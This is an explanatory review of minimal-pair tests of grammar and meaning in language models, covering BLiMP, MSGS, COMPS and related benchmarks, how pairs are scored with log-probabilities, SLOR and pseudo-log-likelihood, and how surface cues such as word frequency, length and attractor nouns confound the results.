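# Minimal-pair tests of grammar and meaning in language models, and the problem of surface cues

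## What minimal pairs test and how surface cues get in the way

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, one meant to be acceptable and the other unacceptable. For example, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" differ only in the verb, and English speakers find the first sentence better. Researchers use these pairs to test what a language model has learned about grammar and meaning. The model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence.

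A pass does not reveal which rule produced it. An English verb in the present tense agrees with its subject, here "keys". A cruder rule, "agree with the nearest noun before the verb", gives the same result in most sentences. In "The keys are on the table" only one noun precedes the verb, so the two rules cannot differ. They can come apart once a second noun stands between the subject and the verb:

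| Beginning of the sentence | Agree with the subject | Agree with the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | is | is |
| The key to the cabinets | is | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | are |

A model that always followed the nearest noun would score 100% on a test made only of the first and last rows. A model that had learned the subject rule would score the same, so that test could not distinguish them. On a test that used all four rows equally often, the nearest-noun model would score 50%. Linguists call the intervening noun in the two middle rows an attractor, because it pulls the verb towards the wrong number.

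### How a language model gives a sentence a probability

A language model assigns a probability to every possible string of words. Most current models do this from left to right. Given the words so far, the model spreads a total probability of 1 over everything that could come next, and the probability of a whole sentence is the product of these steps:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

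The two sentences about the keys share their first five words, so the first five factors are equal and cancel in the comparison. The result then depends on the probability of "are" against "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", and on the probability of "on the table" after each verb. Because the products are tiny, researchers usually work with logarithms. The negative logarithm of a probability is called surprisal. Katz (2026) stresses in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* that the word is meant only in its mathematical sense. Surprisal is zero for an event that is certain to happen and high for a rare one.

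These probabilities come from pretraining, a first round of training on large amounts of text. It adjusts the network's weights so that the words that occur in the text become more probable. Nobody marks any sentence as good or bad. Fine-tuning is a further round of training on labelled examples of one task, such as sentences marked 1 or 0. It turns the network into a classifier that outputs a label for each new sentence.

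### Acceptability, and why the sentences come in pairs

Linguists compared sentences in pairs long before they had neural networks to test. Their main evidence is acceptability, meaning how natural a sentence sounds to native speakers. Acceptability is evidence about grammar rather than grammar itself. Schütze and Sprouse point out in *Judgment Data* that speakers have no conscious access to the grammar in their heads and can only report how good or bad a sentence sounds. In the forced-choice task they describe, a participant sees two sentences and picks the more acceptable one, much as a model does in a minimal-pair test. The task is good at detecting a difference, but it gives only indirect information about the size of that difference and none about where the two sentences fall on the overall scale of acceptability.

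Critics have doubted whether linguists' judgments, often collected informally from a handful of colleagues, are reliable enough to build on. Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, drew 150 contrasts at random from ten years of the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and tested them on 936 people without linguistic training. Their responses agreed with about 95% of the published judgments. *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments* (2026) had large language models choose the more acceptable sentence in 150 pairs from the same journal. The models came close to human judgments, and closer on word forms and agreement than on contrasts that depend on meaning.

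A probability cut-off can't reliably separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, because length and rare words lower a sentence's probability whether or not it is grammatical. Marvin and Linzen (2018) add in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* that no cut-off could work in principle, since there are infinitely many grammatical sentences and their probabilities cannot all stay above a fixed value.

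Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give the pairwise method a formal basis. They suppose that a writer has some message m in mind and usually expresses it grammatically, but makes an error with a small probability ε. The probability of a string s is then a sum over messages and over the two outcomes, g = 1 for a grammatical sentence and g = 0 for an error:

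P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Suppose a grammatical sentence s and an ungrammatical sentence s′ convey the same message m, and s′ is one error away from s. Let K be the number of different errors the writer could have made at that point. If other messages contribute almost nothing, P(s) is about P(m)(1 − ε), and P(s′) is about P(m) × ε(1 − ε)/K. The ratio P(s)/P(s′) is then about K/ε, which depends only on the error and not on the probability of the message.

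When the two messages differ, the ratio keeps an extra factor, the probability of the first message divided by that of the second, which can be small enough to reverse the order. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". Only the first is grammatical, but people write about some "he" far more often than about anyone named Cordelia. A model that gives the second sentence a higher probability may still have learned how "herself" works. The rarity of the name is a confound, a second property that varies with the one under test, so that either could explain the result. Similarly, GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because texts seldom mention more than one moon.

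Some linguists reject minimal-pair tests altogether. They argue that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a comparison differs from people. They also argue that if probability reflected grammar, a threshold should separate good sentences from bad. Hu and colleagues reply that their account predicts no such threshold, because an ungrammatical sentence with a common message can easily be more probable than a grammatical one with a rare message. They tested this on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Probability was poor at separating good and bad sentences when they were unpaired, but within pairs, differences in probability correlated with differences in human judgments. This is a good defence of comparing matched sentences, but it doesn't show which rule a model uses when it gets the comparison right.

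### The first tests on neural networks

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, took up that question with subject-verb agreement, and the example of the keys and the cabinet is theirs. They tested LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word and were the standard language models of the time, on over a million sentences from Wikipedia. One comparison network received only the nouns before the verb, with no sign of how the words group into phrases, yet it correctly predicted whether the verb was singular or plural about 95% of the time. Ordinary text is full of short sentences in which the subject is right next to its verb, so a high average on such text is weak evidence that a model has learned grammar.

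Results on the rare hard sentences were more informative than the overall error rates. An LSTM trained directly to predict the verb's number made errors on 0.83% of sentences overall, but on 17.6% of those with four attractors (nouns between the subject and verb that differ in number from the subject). An LSTM trained as an ordinary language model made errors on 6.78% of sentences overall and did worse than chance on the hardest ones, as one would expect if it were matching the verb to the attractors. A far larger language model from Google made errors on 28.5% of sentences with one attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that training a model to predict the next word was not enough for it to learn subject-verb agreement. This conclusion fitted the models of 2016 but does not hold for later ones.

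Hard sentences are scarce in natural text, so Marvin and Linzen generated about 350,000 pairs from templates, with every combination of singular and plural nouns. They also compared whole sentences, whereas earlier work had compared only the two forms of the verb. Whole-sentence comparison is necessary for pairs like "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here", which differ at the first word, but where the second sentence becomes ungrammatical only at "ever", a word that needs something negative before it. Their LSTM language model chose correctly in 94% of simple agreement pairs but in only 57% of pairs like "The farmer near the parents smiles/smile". Human participants chose correctly in 96% and 85%, respectively.

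The pairs with "ever" also provided early evidence that phrase frequency can confound these tests. Marvin and Linzen used a baseline model based only on how often sequences of up to five words occur. It was right on 6% of the simple "ever" pairs, much worse than guessing. They explain that "most students" is a more common phrase than "no students", so the baseline assigned a higher probability to the sentences with "most". If "no students" had been the more common phrase, the same baseline would have scored well without any information about negation.

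*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) found that small transformers go through a stage of following the nearest-noun rule during pretraining. It scored each combination of singular and plural separately as training went on. At first the models gave a higher probability to the more frequent verb form, such as "is" over "are", whatever the subject. Then they began to match the verb to the noun just before it, and accuracy rose where that noun matched the subject but fell in sentences with an attractor. After that they improved on all combinations. The drop didn't show in the average over all sentences, which rose fairly smoothly.

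Attractors still affect large models to some extent. According to *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026), current transformers reproduce the human pattern in sentences with a prepositional phrase. After a singular subject, an intervening plural noun lowers the surprisal of a wrong plural verb by an estimated 2.4 bits. Such errors do not show that a model lacks the subject rule, because people who know the rule make them too. A model might also answer correctly without the rule, by storing which familiar nouns go with which verbs. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) guards against this by replacing the subject with an invented noun, "wug" or "wugs", while keeping the attractors.

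### Features, shortcuts and inductive bias

A surface feature can be read off the string, such as its length, its capital letters, or whether it contains "the". A linguistic feature depends on grammatical or semantic analysis. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the form of the main verb as one example. "Cats who eat mice are purring" and "Cats who are eating mice purr" both contain a word ending in "-ing", but that word is the main verb only in the first sentence. Searching for "-ing" can't distinguish the two sentences, because the difference depends on which verb is the main one.

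A shortcut is a rule based on surface features that gives right answers on a test without requiring the ability the test is meant to measure. The nearest-noun rule comes close to this. It requires knowing which words are nouns and which nouns are plural, but otherwise it uses only word order and ignores how words combine into phrases.

Whether a model learns the shortcut or the grammatical rule depends partly on its training examples, but not on them alone, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules. A learner's tendency to prefer one rule over others that fit equally well is its inductive bias. This bias comes partly from the network's design, but it can also be learned. Pretraining changes which rule a network is likely to learn during later fine-tuning on a new task.

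### Two kinds of test

Researchers study these questions with two kinds of experiment that are easy to confuse. BLiMP, a large collection of English minimal pairs by Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), is the kind described so far. The tester compares a pretrained model's probabilities for the two sentences in each pair, without training it further. This has a clear advantage over training a classifier to label sentences as acceptable or unacceptable, because with a classifier one can't tell what the network had already learned from what it learned from the labels.

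Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues introduced the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS) to study what a model learns during fine-tuning. The experimenter fine-tunes the model as a classifier on ambiguous data, labelled examples in which a linguistic feature and a surface feature always agree. Suppose "The big dog barked" is labelled 1, "A dog barked" is labelled 0, and all the other examples fit the same pattern. The label could mark the presence of either an adjective or the word "the". The experimenter then tests the classifier on disambiguating data, sentences in which the two features conflict, such as "A big dog barked" and "The dog barked". If the classifier labels these 1 and 0 respectively, it has followed the adjective, and if it labels them 0 and 1, it has followed "the".

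MSGS is therefore not a minimal-pair benchmark in BLiMP's sense, although it uses closely matched sentences. All four sentences about the dog are grammatical, and the test does not compare their probabilities. A BLiMP score reflects what a model learned from pretraining alone, but researchers have to infer which rule produced the score. MSGS shows more directly which rule a model uses, but its task is artificial and it considers only two rules, both chosen in advance by the experimenter.

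Both tests feature in BabyLM, a yearly contest begun in 2023 to train language models on no more text than a child or adolescent hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) puts that amount at 100 million words, and a smaller track allows 10 million. In the first round, the organisers scored the entries on BLiMP without further training and on MSGS after fine-tuning (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*).

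## How BLiMP builds, checks and scores its sentence pairs

BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, contains 67,000 program-generated pairs of English sentences. Earlier tests had each covered a few constructions and used different measures, so their results were hard to compare. Warstadt and colleagues built a single test covering the main topics in English syntax textbooks.

### Templates and vocabulary

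A linguist starts by writing a template for one contrast. For subject-verb agreement, the template might ask for a plural subject, a present-tense verb and a name. The program fills each slot from a vocabulary of over 3,000 entries. Every entry carries labels, such as whether a noun is plural, whether it refers to something living, and what kind of object a verb takes. The program uses these labels to choose words that fit together, then writes the sentence in two versions that differ only as the template specifies. A thousand such pairs make one paradigm. BLiMP has 67 paradigms, which fall into 12 broader phenomena. Here is one pair from each of four phenomena:

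| Phenomenon | Paradigms | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 6 | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. |
| Binding | 7 | Carlos said that Lori helped him. | Carlos said that Lori helped himself. |
| Island effects | 8 | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? |
| Negative polarity items | 7 | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. |

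Binding concerns which noun a pronoun can refer to. "Himself" must refer to someone in its own clause, and the only candidate there is Lori, which is usually a woman's name. An island is a part of a sentence that a question word cannot move out of. In the example, "which" has moved to the front and left "bikes" behind. Negative polarity items are words like "ever" and "any", which need a negative or similar context, so "The truck hasn't ever tipped over" would be grammatical.

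The two sentences in a pair have the same number of vocabulary entries and differ in at most one of them, though their word order may differ. Some sentences are odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but this should do little harm because both sentences in a pair are equally odd.

BLiMP often uses several paradigms to test the same grammatical fact. One changes the noun ("that chair" and "that chairs") and another changes the word before it ("that chair" and "those chair"). The pairs with "that" and "who" show why this is useful. "Danielle finds out that many organizations have alarmed Chad" becomes unacceptable if "who" replaces "that". "Nina has learned who most men sound like" becomes unacceptable if "that" replaces "who". An LSTM chose correctly in 97% of the first kind of pair and 43% of the second, while GPT-2 scored 97% and 56%. A preference for "that" over "who" would produce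 this pattern, so Warstadt and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about a grammatical rule from a single paradigm.

### Two human baselines

A program can follow its template exactly and still produce pairs whose labels English speakers disagree with. To check for this, Warstadt and colleagues paid native speakers in the United States to choose the more acceptable sentence in five pairs from each paradigm. Each pair received 20 judgments, for a total of 6,700. A paradigm stayed in the benchmark only if the majority chose the intended sentence in at least four of its five pairs. Two further paradigms failed this test.

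These judgments provide two human baselines. Aggregate agreement, the share of pairs in which the majority chose the intended sentence, was 96.4%. Individual agreement, the share of single judgments that chose the intended sentence, was 88.6%. If 18 of 20 people choose the intended sentence, the pair counts as a full success in the first figure but as 90% in the second.

A majority vote removes occasional slips of attention. If each person erred at random in 11.4% of judgments, a majority of 20 would almost never be wrong. The 3.6% of cases where the majority still disagreed with the label must therefore be mostly pairs on which many people really do disagree with it. In one island paradigm, BLiMP labels "Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed?" acceptable and "Who have many women's touring embarrassed Spain?" unacceptable, but individuals chose the intended sentence only 61% of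 the time.

Models are usually compared with the individual figure, which is easier to reach. A model that scores 90% does better than the average participant, but it must still fail on some pairs that most people get right.

### From word probabilities to a verdict

A model's BLiMP score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. For a left-to-right model, the tester adds up the logarithms of the word probabilities. With invented numbers, the pair about casseroles might look like this:

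| Word | Acceptable sentence | Unacceptable sentence |
|---|---|---|
| These | −4 | −4 |
| casseroles | −12 | −12 |
| disgust / disgusts | −9 | −11 |
| Kayla | −10 | −9 |
| Sum | −35 | −36 |

The model passes, because −35 is higher than −36. With natural logarithms, a difference of 1 means that the first sentence is about 2.7 times as probable as the second. The acceptable sentence gained a 2-point lead at the verb and lost 1 point of it at "Kayla". If it had lost 3 points there, the model would have failed the pair even though it gave the right verb the higher probability.

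A tester can avoid this by comparing only the probabilities of the verb, as Linzen and colleagues did. Warstadt and colleagues tried both this method and whole-sentence scoring on the paradigms that allow both, and found similar averages. But Transformer-XL, a language model from 2019, did much worse on agreement and binding when scored on whole sentences, while GPT-2 did better on binding. Scoring a single word also fails when the information that determines the correct form comes later. Gallagher and Heyer (2026), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment*, tested noun endings that depend on the form of the verb, which often comes last in Georgian. In such sentences, a left-to-right model assigns the noun's probability before it reaches the verb, so they scored these models on whole sentences.

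Masked models need a different method. Developers train models such as BERT to fill in blanks from the words on both sides, so these models do not provide a left-to-right probability. The tester instead hides one word at a time and adds up the results:

PLL(s) = Σ log P(wᵢ | all the other words of s)

This sum is the pseudo-log-likelihood. It is "pseudo" because the terms do not combine into a true probability for the sentence.

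In practice, models work with tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Suppose a model splits "casseroles" into "casser" and "oles". If the tester hides only "oles", the visible "casser" makes it easy to guess, and the rare word scores too high. Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMP-RO*, point to a word-level variant that avoids this by also hiding the later pieces of the same word.

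### Adjusting for length and word frequency

Longer sentences and rarer words lower a summed log-probability, so a pair that differs in either can give the wrong result. A common correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

SLOR(s) = (log P(s) − log Pᵤ(s)) / |s|

Here Pᵤ(s) is the unigram probability of the sentence, the product of its words' overall frequencies, and |s| is its length. Subtracting the unigram term compensates for rare words, and dividing by |s| compensates for length. Hu and colleagues show that SLOR measures how much, on average, the preceding words raise each word's probability above its usual frequency.

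The following numbers are also invented. The second pair is translated into English from a Chinese pair in *ZhoBLiMP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024). In that pair, leaving out "is" makes the sentence unacceptable.

| Sentence | Length | log P | log Pᵤ | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truck has clearly tipped over | 6 | −31 | −46 | 2.50 |
| The truck has ever tipped over | 6 | −30 | −44 | 2.33 |
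| He is a driver | 4 | −16 | −24 | 2.00 |
| He driver | 2 | −15 | −16 | 0.50 |

The model fails both pairs under summed log-probability but passes both under SLOR. In the first pair, summed log-probability favors "ever" because it is more common than "clearly". In the second, it favors the unacceptable sentence because that sentence has fewer words.

*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that SLOR was the best of several scores at predicting how people rate single sentences in experiments with earlier models, but that PenLP, which corrects only for length, works better for newer ones.

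Correcting for length can lower accuracy on BLiMP. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) reports that base versions of Llama-3, Yi-1.5 and Qwen2 (those not trained to follow instructions) scored between 83% and 87% by summed log-probability but only 74% to 76% after division by length. Division can change the result only if the two lengths differ, and sentences with the same number of words can differ in tokens. Suppose a model treats "disgust" as one token but splits "disgusts" into two. In the casserole example, the acceptable sentence then averages −35/4 = −8.75 and the unacceptable one −36/5 = −7.2, so the unacceptable sentence scores higher. The plain sum is therefore safer for pairs already matched in word count.

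Rare words can also affect the result when both sentences contain them. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) regenerated all 67 paradigms with common, rare and very rare nouns, verbs and adjectives. The rarest words occur at most about once in six million words of text. The average accuracy of seven base models fell only from 77.5% with common words to 76.0% with the rarest, but results for some paradigms changed much more, with accuracy on one set of passive sentences falling by 14 points. To prefer "Splicers weren't readjusted" to "Splicers weren't flounced", a model has to have learned from few examples that "flounce" doesn't normally take an object. In eight paradigms where models declined, human accuracy also fell, from 97.7% to 87.7%, even leaving out the pairs on which participants couldn't decide.

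Accuracy rose by 9 points, however, on agreement across a relative clause that contains an attractor. White and Arase suggest that rare words remove misleading phrases. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the wrong verb "have" would form the familiar sequence "sergeants have", which becomes much less familiar when "zombis" replaces "sergeants". Some errors on ordinary BLiMP sentences may therefore come from common word combinations.

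### Why the two sentences should mean the same

Neither correction removes the effect of meaning, so Hu and colleagues want both sentences of a pair to convey nearly the same message. Their account also implies that the log-probabilities of the acceptable and unacceptable sentences should be positively correlated across pairs. If the message largely determines a sentence's probability, both sentences should be fairly probable in a pair about a common topic and improbable in a pair about an unusual one.

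They correlated strongly in three English and two Chinese collections. Hu and colleagues also estimated how similar in meaning the two sentences in each pair were, using a separate model that represents sentences as lists of numbers. The correlation was generally weaker for pairs whose meanings differed more.

Some published pairs are very poorly matched. One consists of a sentence about apples that fell a short way and weren't badly bruised, and "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". A model's preference between them could depend as much on subject matter as on grammar. BLiMP's pairs are matched far more closely, though some more closely than others. Adding an "s" to the verb in "These casseroles disgust Kayla" breaks the grammar but keeps the meaning. "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" and "Rose wasn't boasting Mark" contain different verbs, so a failure on that pair is weaker evidence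 that the model lacks the rule being tested.

Some linguists, including Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), object to comparing sentences in pairs, because people can judge a sentence without seeing a second one. According to Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, the complaint is that the tests hold people to a much higher standard than models.

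Hu and colleagues reply that a fair test must suit the test-taker's abilities, just as a squirrel's intelligence shouldn't be judged by its skill with a Rubik's cube. Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical also tests whether it knows the word "grammatical" and can answer questions. A model could have learned the grammar and still fail because it had never seen the word.

The objection has less force against BLiMP's own human baselines, because the participants also chose between two sentences. It does count against the broader claim that a model's probabilities can identify an ungrammatical sentence without a paired sentence for comparison. Hu and colleagues tried five scores, including SLOR, on unpaired sentences, and even the best ranked a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one no more than 75% of the time.

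### Scores from 2019 to 2026

The first results showed large differences between phenomena. These are the percentages correct for the three neural models that Warstadt and colleagues tested, with individual human agreement for comparison:

| | LSTM | Transformer-XL | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | 69.8 | 69.6 | 81.5 | 88.6 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 80.1 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
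| Binding | 73.5 | 74.7 | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| Island effects | 46.6 | 48.4 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| Negative polarity items | 51.7 | 55.2 | 78.9 | 88.1 |

A model that only counted sequences of up to five words scored 61.2% overall. GPT-2 came close to people on agreement but was 14 points behind them on islands, where the other two neural models were no better than chance. GPT-2 probably did better than those two because it was trained on more text, about 8 billion tokens compared with roughly 100 million. Making GPT-2 larger did not help, since four versions with between 117 million and 1.6 billion parameters scored about the same.

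BLiMP scores based on summed log-probability have hardly risen since GPT-2. The seven base models in White and Arase's experiments, including two versions of Google's Gemma 4 from 2026, averaged 79.7% on the original BLiMP. This result depends heavily on the scoring method, so it does not show that models have learned no more grammar since then.

White and Arase also asked models whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the probabilities of the answer "Yes" for the two sentences. On the regenerated pairs, the instruction-trained version of Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters scored 88.3% this way, but only 58.9% by summed log-probability. The base version scored 81.1% when asked and 77.4% by summed log-probability. Instruction training probably changes what text the model expects, so the probability of a bare sentence is less informative about its grammar. The smallest Gemma model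 scored only 52.9% when asked, which fits Hu and colleagues' warning that direct questions can underestimate a model. For the larger instruction-trained models, however, summed log-probability gave the lower score.

### Language models as judges of the labels

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested in November 2026 whether models that answer such questions well could be a cheap replacement for the people who check a benchmark. They used the 348 BLiMP pairs with published human judgments, about 20 per pair, and 1,693 pairs from *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a benchmark for Quebec French, with 12 judgments each. They counted a label as bad if half or fewer of the judges chose the intended sentence, which was the case for 19 of the English pairs and 112 of the French ones.

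Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna each checked every pair in two ways, by choosing the better sentence and by rating each sentence separately from 1 to 5. Tang and Qu also treated the three models as a panel that decided by majority choice. They compared the panel's choices, and each model's own choices and ratings, with the judgments of panels of one, three and five people.

On BLiMP, the models' choices matched the human majority in 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more often than five people voting together (93.4%). Yet each model caught only 9% to 20% of the bad labels, while a single person caught 47%. Agreement can be high despite these misses because bad labels are rare, and a checker that approved every label in BLiMP would be right about 95% of the time. Separate ratings caught more bad labels, 38% to 52%, but also rejected many good pairs. On a score that combines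 bad labels caught with false alarms, the best model did slightly better than one person, but no model matched three people. That comparison is uncertain because the English data has only 19 bad labels.

The errors also favoured the models the benchmark is meant to test. Tang and Qu ran ten smaller open models on both sets, looking only at pairs whose labels people supported. They used Gemini's ratings as their main filter, a choice they made before scoring any of the ten models. The models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on the pairs Gemini rejected than on those it accepted. Rejected pairs were also harder in all 70 combinations of a tested model and a checker.

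Part of this gap would appear with any checker, because sentences that divide people tend to be hard for models too. Pairs that one human judge rejected were 13.7 points harder, and those that a majority of three rejected were 21.7 points harder. But when the models chose between sentences, they rejected about as many pairs as three people did, and those pairs were 27 to 32 points harder.

For example, one French pair differs only in whether a painter makes good use of "matériaux" or "médiums". Of the human judges, 92% chose the intended "matériaux", but all seven checkers rejected the pair, and eight of the ten tested models preferred "médiums". Removing such a pair hides a difference between models and speakers. Tang and Qu suspect that the checkers and the tested models share preferences because they were trained on similar text, though their data can't establish the cause.

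Deleting every pair that the main filter rejected raised the average score by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random left it unchanged. In French, the filter removed 426 pairs, of which only 85 had bad labels, and missed 27 pairs that did. The models scored 3.4 points higher on the French pairs it kept than on those kept after filtering by human judgments. On BLiMP, where the filter removed only 31 pairs, the two methods gave the same average. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, with at most two of the 45 pairs of models switching places. Such filtering is therefore a bigger problem for claims that models have mastered grammar than for claims that one model is better than another.

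Tang and Qu then repeated the experiment on 756 Dutch pairs, with the method fixed in advance. The rejected pairs were 13.4 points harder, and removing them raised scores by 1.6 points more than removing pairs at random. As on BLiMP, filtering by the model gave about the same average score as filtering by people. Tang and Qu recommend sending the pairs that a model rejects to human judges instead of deleting those pairs.

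### Versions in other languages

Researchers have applied the method to more than a hundred languages, making the pairs in different ways. Liu and colleagues followed BLiMP's approach for Chinese, with 118 paradigms built from templates that Chinese linguists wrote. Popa and colleagues had linguists write 493 Romanian pairs by hand and used Claude Opus 5.5 to help generate 5,942 more, which people then checked. MultiBLiMP covers 101 languages by altering sentences from grammatically annotated collections, but people did not validate the pairs. The newer *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests only polarity items, with 12,866 pairs in 33 languages. Small models trained on one language often do surprisingly well on these tests. On the Chinese pairs, a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained on books scored 83.0%, about the same as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. People agreed with 94.6%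 of the labels. On the handwritten Romanian pairs, a Romanian version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters scored 90%, compared with 82% for the multilingual EuroLLM with 9 billion and 96% for people. Rare forms remain difficult for models. Gallagher and Heyer found that most models did worst on the Georgian ergative, a case ending for certain subjects that is over 20 times rarer than the nominative in the collection they used.

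## Minimal pairs about meaning

A well-matched pair that tests grammar keeps the message the same in both sentences, but a pair that tests meaning has to change the message, which usually requires changing the words. To test whether a model has learned that robins fly and penguins don't, a tester has to write "robin" in one sentence and "penguin" in the other. The two words differ in frequency and in how often they occur near "fly", and either difference could determine the result.

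A model can also choose the right sentence by remembering which wording is more common. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, point out that "The fox chased the rabbit" is more common in text than "The rabbit chased the fox", so a model could prefer it without knowing anything about foxes. BLiMP mostly avoids these problems because its pairs about meaning depend on small words such as "ever", but tests of what ordinary nouns and verbs mean need other controls.

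### Questions and lures in the BLiMP supplement

For the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, the organisers wrote templates for five further sets of pairs. They released the sets two weeks before the results deadline so that entrants could not tune their models to them. One set tests word order in questions, and the other four are closer to tests of meaning. As in BLiMP, a model passes if it gives the whole acceptable text a higher probability than the unacceptable one.

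The hypernym set tests words for broader categories, such as "plant" for "herb". "If he is growing herbs, then he is growing plants" is valid, but it becomes invalid if "basil" replaces "plants". The set also contains negated pairs. "If he isn't growing herbs, that means he isn't growing basil" is valid, but it becomes invalid if "plants" replaces "basil". A model that always favoured "plants", perhaps because it is a common word, would pass the first pair and fail the second.

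The question-answer sets test whether a model can recognize the kind of answer a question requires. In the easy set, the right answer to "What did you purchase?" is "Bread" and the wrong one is "David". Word association alone would be enough to choose correctly, since people often purchase bread. In the tricky set, the wrong answer has the stronger association. For example, "Who mopped?" requires a person, such as "A doctor", but the wrong answer is "The tiles", which is more closely associated with mopping.

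Turn-taking pairs test whether pronouns change correctly between speakers. After "Did you say that you will go somewhere after the movie is over?", the reply "No, I didn't" is acceptable and "No, you didn't" is not. A model could pass by learning that "you" in a question goes with "I" in the answer, so some items include a misleading pronoun. The right reply to "Did we say that you finished?" is "Yes, you did", but a model relying on the "you" in the question would choose "Yes, I did".

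Warstadt and colleagues reported these 2023 scores, which are percentages of correct answers. Llama 2 and RoBERTa were trained on large datasets and are included for comparison. ELC-BERT won the contest's two main tracks, and OPT-125M was a baseline. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Training text | Hypernyms | Easy questions | Tricky questions | Turn-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 50 | 85 | 63 | 83 |
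| RoBERTa | 30 billion tokens | 48 | 87 | 72 | 73 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 47 | 85 | 63 | 92 |
| OPT-125M | 100 million words | 46 | 76 | 47 | 82 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 48 | 68 | 44 | 83 |
| OPT-125M | 10 million words | 50 | 54 | 31 | 57 |

The OPT-125M model trained on 10 million words preferred the wrong answer in more than two thirds of the tricky pairs, which is worse than guessing and consistent with following the lure. Length may also contribute, because some tricky pairs set a long right answer against a short wrong one, such as "Several minutes ago" against "Dinner" after "When did you eat?", and a summed log-probability favours the shorter text. With 165 tricky pairs and only 64 easy ones, differences of a few points mean little.

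Near-chance scores on hypernyms are harder to interpret. The models could be guessing, or they could have word preferences that cancel out across the set. Warstadt and colleagues hesitate to conclude that the models know nothing about categories, because the sentences are unnatural and an invalid statement need not be improbable. People often write false sentences but seldom make agreement errors like "casseroles disgusts".

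### COMPS and the wug that can fly

Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, removed the effect of noun frequency by scoring only the words that the two sentences share. For "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly", they compared

log P(can fly | A robin) with log P(can fly | A penguin)

The comparison excludes the probability of "robin" itself, but the association between "robin" and "fly" can still affect it, so the wrong nouns were chosen to vary in how similar they are to the right one. For "has striped patterns", the right noun is "zebra", and the wrong ones are "horse" (close to it in a hierarchy of categories), "deer" (which shares many of its properties), "giraffe" (which occurs in similar texts) and "bat" (chosen at random).

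The collection has 49,280 such pairs. Misra and colleagues tested 22 models on them, none with more than 6 billion parameters. The models did well when the wrong noun was random, but their accuracy fell by as much as 25 points when it was similar to the right one. The best model was GPT-J, an open model from 2021. It chose correctly against all four wrong nouns only 53% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing.

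A second set tests inheritance, the inference that a new member of a category has the category's properties. It introduces an invented word, as in "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly", and compares this with the same text with "penguin" in place of "robin". A model can't have memorised a sentence about wugs flying, but it could still pass by associating "robin" with "fly", without connecting either word to the wug.

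The third set prevents this by putting both animals in the text. After "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin", the acceptable conclusion is that a wug can fly, and the unacceptable one is that a dax can. Both versions contain "robin" and "penguin" in the same places, so the model has to use which new animal is a robin and which is a penguin. The sentence about the penguin is a distractor, and it comes either before the sentence about the robin or between it and the conclusion.

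GPT-J's log-probabilities for "has hooves" show the effect on one item.

| Version | Text before "has hooves" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A horse / A dog | −3.83 | −4.96 |
| New word | A fep is a horse / a dog. Therefore, a fep | −2.15 | −3.39 |
| Distractor first | A wug is a dog. A fep is a horse. Therefore, a fep / a wug | −2.92 | −2.90 |
| Distractor between | A fep is a horse. A wug is a dog. Therefore, a fep / a wug | −3.62 | −3.09 |

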